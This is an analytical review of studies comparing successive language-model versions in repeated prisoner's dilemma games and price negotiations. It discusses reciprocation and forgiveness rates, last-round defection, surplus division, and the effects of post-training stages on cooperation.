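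None of the three models combined the traits that made tit-for-tat successful in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament: not defecting first, punishing defection and then forgiving it. Llama 2 forgave cooperative opponents but was slow to punish them, while Llama 3 punished them and rarely forgave.

### Reciprocation and forgiveness from version to version

Conditional rates also help with a problem in Affonso's data, where small and large models faced different opponents. If q is the share of previous rounds in which the opponent cooperated, then, ignoring the first round,

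cooperation rate = q × P(C|C) + (1 − q) × P(C|D)

If a model responds only to the last move, a different mix of opponents changes q but not the two conditional rates. Some strategies also depend on earlier moves, so the correction is only partial. For example, grim trigger's reciprocation rate is 25 per cent in the sample game and 100 per cent against an opponent that never defects. Affonso's rates also pool ten different games.

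The table gives the rates for successive models in the same size tier, in percentages:

| Model | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 |
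| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The decline in OpenAI's mini series involved two separate changes. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, forgiveness fell by more than two-thirds, while reciprocation hardly changed. Between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, reciprocation collapsed. GPT-5 Mini's retaliation rate of 97 per cent is misleading because the model defected almost as often after cooperation. Among the larger models, reciprocation fell by more than half with GPT-5.3 and mostly recovered with GPT-5.4, while forgiveness stayed low throughout.

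Google's Flash series became more cooperative but less forgiving. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about twice as often overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but after a defection it cooperated only 5 or 6 times in 1,875 chances. A single misunderstanding could therefore end the cooperation, and a firm that looked only at the overall cooperation rate would wrongly expect a more easygoing partner.

A model's forgiveness rate can be used to estimate how long mutual defection between two copies of it would last. If both have just defected and each cooperates in the next round with probability f, the forgiveness rate, the chance that at least one cooperates is 1 − (1 − f)². The average wait until that happens is one divided by this chance, or about 3 rounds for GPT-4o Mini, 9 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 11 for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 150 for Gemini 3 Flash. The estimate is rough because the forgiveness rate also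 includes rounds after the model cooperated and its opponent did not. But it casts doubt on Affonso's statement that forgiveness rates of 4 to 9 per cent prevent permanent mutual defection, because two copies of Opus 4.6 that fell into mutual defection in a ten-round game would often stay there until the end.

The two Claude Opus models look the same on both measures. Opus 4.5 cooperated after 7 of 172 defections and Opus 4.6 after 8 of 179. Sonnet's forgiveness rate fell by about half, from 20 of 227 to 9 of 222. The drop could easily be due to chance, because there are so few cases and many come from the same games.

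Affonso classifies the larger Claude models as "strict reciprocators", close to tit-for-tat, and the Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders", close to grim trigger. A model counts as a grudge-holder if its forgiveness rate is below 3 per cent. A perfect tit-for-tat player would therefore be a grudge-holder, because it never cooperates right after an opponent's defection. GPT-4.1's rate is also below 3 per cent, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. Separating the two strategies would require measuring how often each model cooperates with an opponent that defected earlier but has since returned to cooperation, which can be computed from the published data.

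Llama 3.3 70B has the strangest result, cooperating more often after its opponent defected (22.2 per cent) than after its opponent cooperated (14.3 per cent). Affonso suggests that this may come from contrarian reasoning in the training data or from RLHF, but pooling the games could also produce it. Suppose a model cooperates 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another, whatever its opponent does. If opponents defect more often in the second game, the pooled results will show the model cooperating more often after defection than after cooperation.

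### The last round

Nobody can retaliate after the last round, and Affonso's prompts numbered each round, so the models could tell when they had reached it. The table gives cooperation rates for the seven cooperative models whose round-by-round results the paper prints:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
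| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet's average cooperation rate rose by only 2 percentage points from version 4.5 to 4.6, but its last-round rate rose by 27 (approximate 95 per cent interval 13 to 41), which is unlikely to be noise. The two versions averaged 73 and 72 per cent over the first nine rounds, so the rise in the overall average came from the last round. Affonso's summary that Anthropic's larger models maintain 57 per cent cooperation in the final round fits three of the four models but not Sonnet 4.5.

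Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine and in none in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero in round ten, so the last-round defection continued in the new version even though average cooperation changed. Affonso presents last-round defection as a Google pattern, but GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, did almost the same thing.

Last-round defection also pulls Gemini 3 Pro's reciprocation rate below its level in earlier rounds, because one in nine of the responses counted comes from round ten. If about as many of its opponents cooperated in round nine as in other rounds, its rate without the last round would be roughly 87 per cent instead of 77.5, close to Claude's.

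Claude Opus 4.6 may have played the last round just like any other, cooperating with almost every cooperative opponent and almost no defectors. At its usual conditional rates, it would have reached 57 per cent cooperation in round ten if about 59 per cent of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. Its choices probably weren't random, but Affonso doesn't split the last-round results by opponent, so this remains a guess.

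### Reputation, strategy and displayed emotion

Reciprocation rates leave out everything a player knows about its opponent besides past moves. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested how much such information affects older and newer models. They repeated an experiment that de Melo had run with people, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as the older models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 as the newer ones.

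The game was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as a choice between two investment projects. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 7 and left the cooperator with 2. The researchers told the models that they were playing with people from an online pool, but the partners were scripts. They varied three things about each partner:

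- **Reputation.** Before the game, the model learned that a questionnaire had rated the partner as cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about them.
- **Strategy.** A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often let defection pass. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage cooperation, while making sure that the model could not end up with more points.
- **Emotion.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, with no caption. A cooperative partner smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the model. A competitive partner did the reverse. Some partners kept a neutral face throughout.

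For each model, de Melo and colleagues measured the effect of these factors with partial eta squared. This is the variation due to one factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. A value near 1 means the factor's effect is large compared with the unexplained variation.

| Player | Strategy | Reputation | Emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
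| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

De Melo and colleagues conclude that the newer models rely more heavily on the partner's strategy. That is clearly true of Gemini, but the measured effect of strategy fell slightly for Claude and GPT. The biggest change in OpenAI's models was that reputation mattered much less. GPT-4o tended to keep distrusting a partner with a bad reputation even when the partner was generous, while GPT-5.2 adjusted better, though still cautiously. For Claude, the effect of reputation grew. All these measured effects also depend on how consistent each player is. A model that behaves almost identically in every run has little unexplained variation, which makes its effects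 larger, while the effects for people are small partly because people differ so much from one another.

The effect of emotion shrank in all three families. Among the newer models, it was statistically significant only for Gemini 3 Flash, and only just. The newer models could still distinguish the facial expressions, because the pictures changed their estimates of how likely the partner was to cooperate. These estimates had less influence on the models' own moves.

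As in Affonso's data, average cooperation was a poor predictor of cooperation in the last round. Claude's average was 56.8 per cent for the older model and 56.7 for the newer one, and both always cooperated with generous partners in the last round (351 out of 351 times and 90 out of 90). OpenAI's average rose from 42.9 to 54.4 per cent, but its last-round cooperation with generous partners fell from 72 per cent to zero. The newer model, GPT-5.2, defected in the last round of all 90 of these games. Yet de Melo and colleagues found that "always cooperate" best described its play over the whole game in most of them.

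Gemini's last-round cooperation with generous partners fell from 73 to 61 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 26 of 30 last rounds when its partner had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 when the reputation was bad. But Affonso groups Gemini 3 Flash with the models that stop cooperating in round ten. The two experiments differ in payoffs, game length, cover story and partners, so last-round defection is not a fixed property of the model either.

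People in the original experiment cooperated in 52 per cent of last rounds with generous partners, far above the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso uses as the human benchmark. The Claude Opus models' last-round cooperation in Affonso's games no longer looks unusual when compared with the 52 per cent figure, although the people and the models faced different opponents.

The comparison is imperfect because the newer models played only 10 games per condition instead of 39, had to explain every decision, which the older models did not have to do in the main experiment, and reasoned before answering. Some of the older models' behaviour may also have been confusion. In a separate game where cooperating earned more whatever the partner did, they cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer models always cooperated.

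De Melo and colleagues also tested six open-weight models, with five games per condition. The partner's strategy had only a weak effect on how much Meta's Llama 4 Scout cooperated, and in some conditions the model cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones. Together with the similar odd result for Llama 3.3 70B, this makes it somewhat more plausible that some Llama models respond poorly to their opponents, however much the pooling of games contributed to the earlier result.

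### Is last-round cooperation a value?

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, something they pursue for its own sake and not for points. The evidence is that they kept cooperating when nobody could punish a defection, and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso concedes that the explanation may be simpler, and that the models were just not inclined to apply backward induction.

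Defecting in the last round requires only the first step of backward induction, which is to notice that no rounds follow and that defection scores higher. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have taken this step but few of the later ones, since a player who completed the induction would have defected from the first round.

Claude Opus 4.6 was very likely able to take this first step, since the older GPT-4.1 did so almost every time. De Melo and colleagues found similar evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at high or maximum reasoning effort, it cooperated with every generous partner in the last round. It also never made a mistake in the separate game where cooperation was always the better choice, so it could evidently compare payoffs. A lack of ability therefore seems an unlikely explanation, at least for the newer Claude models.

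But this doesn't show that the models value anything for its own sake. A model could have learned from its training text that good players use tit-for-tat, and applied that rule in every round whether or not it still made sense. The models' cooperation was also conditional. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally defected in the last round against extortionate partners, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated after a defection in any round. If these models do value something for its own sake, it looks more like returning favours than cooperating in general.

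The models' behaviour in the dictator game doesn't fit a general concern for the other player either. Claude Opus 4.5 gave away far less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, but it cooperated more often in Affonso's last rounds. This is only weak evidence, because Opus may just have more closely followed the advice to give little. The models' mentions of fairness add little, because a model can write about fairness without that influencing its choice.

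A better test would ask the model which move earns the most points in the last round before asking it to choose. If it correctly answers "defect" and then cooperates, it did not cooperate simply because it overlooked the higher-scoring move. Researchers could also compare games of known length with games that might end after any round. Teams at King's College London and Oxford used the second kind in tournaments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two Gemini Flash models, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*. A model that plays tit-for-tat by habit should play the same way in both kinds of game, as should one that values cooperation for its own sake. A one-shot game against a stranger could distinguish between these two models, because there is no earlier cooperation to return and no later round to influence.

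## Concessions and demands in negotiation

In the ultimatum game, one player makes one offer and both players know the sum. In a price negotiation, each side has a limit that the other doesn't know. Someone has to name the first price, and both sides can make further offers and talk in between. They may bluff about their limits or alternatives. Either side can also walk away, so a negotiation can fail even when a deal would have benefited both.

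In the earlier example, the seller's limit is $60 and the buyer's is $100. The prices in between are the bargaining zone, and the $40 difference is the surplus. Suppose the seller asks $110 and the buyer offers $50. The seller comes down to $90, the buyer goes up to $65, the seller comes down to $80, and the buyer offers $70, which the seller accepts. The buyer pays $30 less than their limit and so gets 75 per cent of the surplus, while the seller gets the other 25 per cent.

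A good price is worth less if holding out for it often means losing the deal. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer. Insisting on $70 but reaching agreement only half the time gains the buyer an average of $15 per negotiation, while settling for $80 every time gains $20.

It is important to separate a negotiator's disposition, meaning how much it demands and how readily it concedes, from its skill. Skill is the ability to get more from the same counterpart, counting failed negotiations as zero, and to avoid contracts that lose money. A model that becomes more demanding will get better prices from counterparts that give way and lose deals with those that don't, even if it is no better at negotiating.

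The evidence on how versions differ is weaker for negotiation than for cooperation. The three negotiation studies below include only a handful of pairs in which an older and a newer model from the same series were tested under the same rules, and none of these pairs is from Anthropic. In two of the studies, most of this evidence comes from models negotiating with copies of themselves, which makes skill hard to measure.

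### The path of offers

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in negotiations over the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller's private minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's private maximum was $235,000, which left a $10,000 range for a deal. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The human results came from a 2023 experiment with the same house.

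To describe how each side's offers moved, Shah and colleagues fitted this curve, where x is the turn and y is the offer:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function has an S shape, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The offers move between d − b and d + b, so d is the middle of the range and b is half its width. The size of a sets how fast the offers move, and c shifts the fast part earlier or later. For example, with d = 230 and b = 5 (both in thousands of dollars), a = 1 and c = 3, a buyer would offer about 225.2, 226.2, 230.0, 233.8 and 234.8 in turns 1 to 5.

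The fast part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. Shah and colleagues define a Concession-Rigidity Index as 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the total number of turns. It is close to 1 if the negotiator makes most of its concessions in a short burst and close to 0 if it spreads them over the whole negotiation. In the example it is 0.74. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language:

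| Player | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus | Buyer's index | Seller's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o Mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, but all four models favoured the buyer. When the players could exchange only numbers, no median price changed by more than $500.

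GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 Mini are the closest pair to successive versions. The price stayed the same, but the newer model spread its concessions more evenly as both buyer and seller. Shah and colleagues take the GPT-4.1 Mini buyer's low index as a sign that it was too compliant. But the index measures the timing of concessions, not their size, and this buyer typically paid the lowest price the seller could accept.

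The curves are also less reliable than the prices. The negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average, which leaves few offers from each side for fitting a curve with four parameters.

The buyers' low prices may come partly from their instructions. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print are from a second set of experiments, and they give the buyer a target price of $225,000, exactly the seller's limit. A buyer that followed such a prompt would fixate on this figure, though Shah and colleagues interpret the fixation as a failure to judge the situation. The sellers' behaviour looks more like a lack of skill, since they often revealed their limit early, against instructions.

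The second set of experiments used six scenarios that varied the time pressure on each side and the quality of its alternatives. Each scenario was run with and without a description of the house and the prices of similar homes. With this information, GPT-4.1 Mini's median price was between $230,000 and $233,800, while GPT-4o Mini's was $225,000 in every scenario. Without it, GPT-4.1 Mini's median was also $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4o Mini's was the same in five. Whether a researcher finds that the new version favours the seller more therefore depends largely on whether the scenarios include this information.

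The models responded poorly to bargaining power. When o4-mini had the house description, its median price was $226,300 with a strong seller and $235,000 with a strong buyer, though one would expect a strong seller to get the higher price.

Shah and colleagues also counted how often negotiators invented an outside option, such as a rival offer. The rate was 7 per cent for o4-mini, 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano and 3 per cent for people. Another model, GPT-4.1, labelled the tactics, and its labels matched those of human reviewers only moderately well, so these differences are too small to show that one model bluffs more than another.

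Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better. Their data can't establish this, because every model negotiated with itself. At a price of $225,000, the same model got the best possible result as the buyer and the worst as the seller.

### Better prices and lost deals

*AgoraBench*, a benchmark from Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, scores models only as buyers. It covers nine products and nine market settings, including a monopoly and markets in which either side may lie. The score for a completed deal is

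1.01 × (W − P)/(W − C) + 0.88 × (I − P)/(I − C) + 1.10 × A

where W is the most the buyer will pay, P is the final price, C is the seller's cost and I is the initial asking price. A measures how similar the product is to the one the buyer wanted, and is 1 if it is the same. Oh and colleagues set the weights so that the score would predict which of two negotiations people preferred.

Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the seller asks $550, and the buyer will pay up to $500. If A is 1, a deal at $450 scores 2.20 and a deal at $500 scores 1.40. A failed negotiation scores 0. The score gives a lot of credit for reaching a deal, even at the buyer's limit.

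Averaged over the nine markets, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.26, GPT-4o 1.25 and GPT-4o Mini 1.24. GPT-3.5 Turbo also closed the most deals, at 88.5 per cent, compared with 83.9 for GPT-4o and 79.0 for GPT-4o Mini. The averages show no progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest change. The paper is also inconsistent about GPT-4o's average for the single-product markets, giving 1.27 in one table and 1.13 in another.

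Google's Pro series did improve in a separate test of anchoring, which is the pull that the first price in a negotiation exerts on the final one. Oh and colleagues varied the seller's opening price for a camera and also let the buyer open. The table gives the average price each model paid:

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
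| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

All three models paid less when the seller's opening price was lower. Both Pro models did even better when they made the first offer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse.

As a buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $12 to $26 less than Gemini 1.0 Pro. Its score, which counts failed deals as zero, was also higher in all three conditions, which suggests that it did not get lower prices simply by demanding more and losing more deals. When the seller opened at $550, for example, the score rose from 1.63 to 2.18. This is the clearest gain in skill between versions in these studies, though it covers one product and probably rests on about ten negotiations per condition.

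Oh and colleagues also describe backward concessions, in which a negotiator withdraws an offer and makes a worse one. They report these especially in smaller models and print one example. GPT-4o Mini, with a budget of $500, offered $480 for a camera, then $475, then $450. It then returned to $480, which the seller accepted. People usually move toward the other side's position, and a human seller might have left, but this buyer paid no more than its first offer. One transcript cannot show how often this happens or whether newer versions do it less.

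The benchmark also includes later models, but their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 1.13 on single products with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the seller, and GPT-5.1 scored 1.85 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller. GPT-5.1 closed 99.6 per cent of its deals, so some of its higher score may come from a seller that agreed more easily.

A comparison within each of the later models helps to separate skill from disposition. In one condition, the models chose their own offers. In another, they followed a fixed schedule that started at half the buyer's budget and rose steadily to the full budget. The table gives the share of single-product negotiations that ended in a deal and the buyer's average gain per attempt, with failures counted as zero:

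| Buyer | Deals, own offers | Gain, own offers | Deals, fixed schedule | Gain, fixed schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.6% | $22.50 | 50.4% | $25.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | $6.10 | 67.1% | $40.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | $14.40 | 12.2% | $6.30 |

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own offers, it almost always reached a deal but gained little. With the fixed schedule of offers, it made a third fewer deals, but its average gain rose more than sixfold. It had been conceding far more with its own offers than this seller required. The same schedule cut DeepSeek-V3.2's gain by more than half, so a tougher opening does not always help.

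In a third condition, Oh and colleagues gave the models the scoring formula and told them to estimate the seller's cost. All three models gained more than with their usual prompt, and each still closed at least 99 per cent of its deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain rose to $19.60. Since it did much better with the same weights, its poor result under the usual prompt was partly due to how it negotiated by default.

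### Loss-making contracts and the division of surplus

In the largest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen series). A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40.

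If demand averages 40, a buyer who orders 40 units can expect revenue of about $2,161, because some units may go unsold. The seller spends $1,200 to make the 40 units, so the bargaining zone for the payment runs from $1,200 to $2,161. One buyer offered $2,400 and wrote that this left a small profit, but its expected loss was about $239. The prompts told both sides to reject contracts that lose money, so a model that accepted one either miscalculated or failed to follow instructions, whatever its disposition.

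The main experiment had each model negotiate with itself 240 times. Liang and Xu sort the models into three tiers:

| Tier | Models | Share of possible surplus achieved | Average rounds | Agreements that lost one side money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
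| Baseline | GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Higher-tier models wasted less of the surplus and made fewer bad contracts, but took longer to agree. Liang and Xu report that all the factors they tested together explain only 7 per cent of the variation in how much surplus the models created, and that capability accounts for 66 per cent of that explained variation. Tier itself explains about 5 per cent of the total variation in surplus created and about 1 per cent of the variation in how the models divided it.

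The baseline tier consists of older models, so the gap between tiers mixes generation with size. Two pairs come close to successive versions:

| Measure | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-making agreements | 36.2% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Average rounds | 3.40 | 2.43 | 2.45 | 3.11 |
| Buyer's share of surplus | 39.8% | 41.9% | 44.3% | 51.4% |

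The Gemini pair is the better comparison, because both models can reason before answering. The OpenAI pair skips GPT-4.1 Mini and moves from a model without reasoning to one with it. The other model without reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B, also had a high rate of bad contracts, 20.0 per cent. The improvement between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini may therefore come from reasoning, other changes between generations, or both.

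In the OpenAI pair, skill improved greatly while the average division of surplus hardly changed. GPT-4o Mini's average is hard to interpret, though, because more than a third of its agreements left one side with a loss. In the Gemini pair, the buyer's share rose by 7 points, and bad contracts, already rare, disappeared.

A buyer's share of the surplus in self-play depends on how well the model sells as well as how well it buys. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 per cent from Qwen3-Max sellers. To separate the two effects, Liang and Xu paired the three flagship models with one another. Qwen3-Max took about 61 per cent when buying from Gemini 3 Pro but kept only 27 per cent on average when selling, so weak selling explains much of the 91 per cent.

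In self-play, Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly, with 54 per cent going to the buyer. Against the other flagships it took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller, the best result in both roles. Its first offers claimed between 82 and 92 per cent of the surplus. All 1,440 negotiations between flagships ended in agreement, so these demands never prevented a deal. Its success may be due as much to its tendency to make high demands, and to counterparts that never walked away, as to skill.

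A larger model can also have an advantage over a smaller one of the same generation. GPT-5 Mini got 35 per cent of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent when it was the buyer. Liang and Xu also mention *Project Deal*, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of Anthropic employees and more capable agents got better prices. This suggests that such advantages extend beyond simulated contracts, but a more capable agent is not necessarily a newer version.

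The prompt had a larger effect on how the surplus was divided than either of the version changes in the table. Liang and Xu gave each side a discount factor; a factor of 0.9, for example, means that a deal loses 10 per cent of its value with each extra round. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer got 40 per cent of the surplus on average. With the factors reversed, the buyer got 71 per cent. Theory predicts about 13 and 91 per cent, so the results shifted in the predicted direction but stayed closer to an even split.

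Removing conversation also changed the outcome for some models. GPT-5 Mini's buyers got 41.9 per cent of the surplus when the two sides could exchange messages and 51.3 per cent when they could exchange only numbers, a larger change than the difference between either pair of versions. Conversation had only a small effect in Shah and colleagues' house sale, but that evidently does not hold for every model and task.

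### Cooperation as a guide to demands

Affonso argues that how often a model cooperates is unrelated to how much it demands in negotiations. The 25-model comparison of cooperation also included three negotiation games: the Nash demand game, a game of alternating offers and a negotiation over several issues. When models played one another, their average demands were between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, regardless of their cooperation rates.

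Affonso writes that a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time does not demand less than others, but the support for this is weaker than it sounds. The only models with rates that high are the larger Claude models, which the range leaves out because they played only fixed strategies. Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent in the Nash demand game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Since OpenAI's newest small models rarely cooperated, less cooperative models may demand more.

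Demands within this range can lead to different outcomes. In the Nash demand game, two players who each demand 51 per cent get nothing, while two who each demand 32 per cent leave 36 per cent unclaimed.

Liang and Xu's results give some independent support for treating cooperation and bargaining separately. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, cooperation in Affonso's games collapsed, while the buyer's share in self-play rose by only 2 points. If both sides had become tougher, they might still have divided the surplus as before, but they would probably have taken longer to agree. GPT-5 Mini's negotiations were instead about a round shorter than GPT-4o Mini's. The less cooperative model therefore did not obviously bargain harder, although the two studies used very different tasks and prompts.

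Until a study measures both cooperation rates and demands in the same models, a firm has no good reason to assume that whether a new version's cooperation rate has changed shows whether its demands have changed too. Affonso's published data could help to settle this, because they include the negotiation games for all 25 models, including two successive versions each of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. A researcher could calculate each model's average demand against the fixed strategies and compare it with the model's cooperation rate.

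## What each stage of post-training does

Cooperation in Affonso's games collapsed from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but nobody outside OpenAI can trace the collapse to a particular training step. OpenAI released only the finished models, and it may have changed the pretraining text, the example answers, the ratings and the reinforcement learning all at once.

Some developers of open models also publish the weights from earlier points in training. A researcher can then run the same games on the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference optimization or reinforcement learning. All three share the same pretraining, so a difference between two consecutive checkpoints comes either from the training between them or from chance.

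Each stage of post-training combines data and methods, and its effect builds on earlier training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning checkpoints on questions about characters with false beliefs. It cautions that its results show the cumulative effect of the stages, not what each one added.

The most detailed comparison of this kind for cooperation is CoopShift, which builds on an earlier finding by many of the same researchers.

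### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, asked whether language models cooperate more when they can see more of the past. In theory a longer record should help, because a player can't reward or punish moves it doesn't know about. They tested seven open-weight models on a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and two other games:

- In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and hope that the other side returns some of it.
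- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, plus a bonus for the lower claimant and minus a penalty for the higher. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, though both would do well if they both claimed the maximum.

Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told them to aim for long-term rewards and put the chance of another round at 99 per cent. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

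Most models cooperated little when they could see no previous rounds. Seeing one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but in many cases it fell again as more rounds became visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time with two rounds visible, 36.2 per cent with five and 20.6 per cent with 80. Liu and colleagues call this decline the memory curse and report it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more. The count of declines is generous because it includes Mistral 7B in the trust game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8 per cent with two rounds visible to 34.8 per cent with 80.

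The contents of the record seem to matter more than its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. They also paired players shown two rounds with players shown 80. The players shown 80 cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama 4 Scout.

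A plausible explanation is that one defection provokes retaliation, and both remain in the history the models see long enough to provoke more. This would fit the very low forgiveness rates in Affonso's data and a 2021 experiment, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which long memories also reduced cooperation among people. Having the models write out their reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse, as the next section discusses.

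### Seven lineages, before and after each stage

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked at which stage of training the memory curse appears. They took three checkpoints from each of seven open lineages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a later one they call "Aligned". For the aligned checkpoint, four lineages used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and two used RLHF. The seventh, a mathematics model called DeepSeekMath, used GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

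The seven games included the public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The other four, each for three players, were:

- **Resource game.** Players draw on a shared resource, and each unit earns less the more they take in total.
- **Donation game.** A player can pay a cost to benefit each of the two others. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma.
- **Volunteer's dilemma.** Everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost, so each would like someone else to do it.
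- **Assurance game.** A joint project pays well if enough players join, while staying out pays a smaller but certain amount.

Liu and colleagues used 84 combinations of payoffs and group sizes. For each one, copies of a checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds, five times with only the last two rounds visible and five times with the last 40. As before, the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, and it did not reveal when the game would stop. The next table leaves out the traveler's dilemma, where players choose an amount, and averages the six games in which they either cooperate or don't:

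| Checkpoint | Change in cooperation with 40 rounds visible instead of two | Lineages in which it fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| Fine-tuned | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| Aligned | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

Most of the extra decline was therefore already there after supervised fine-tuning. But the estimates are rough because there are only seven lineages. The 95 per cent intervals for the extra decline relative to base, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from 0.2 to 13.7 points for the fine-tuned checkpoints and from 2.9 to 16.7 for the aligned ones. The further 2.8 points between the fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints could easily be chance.

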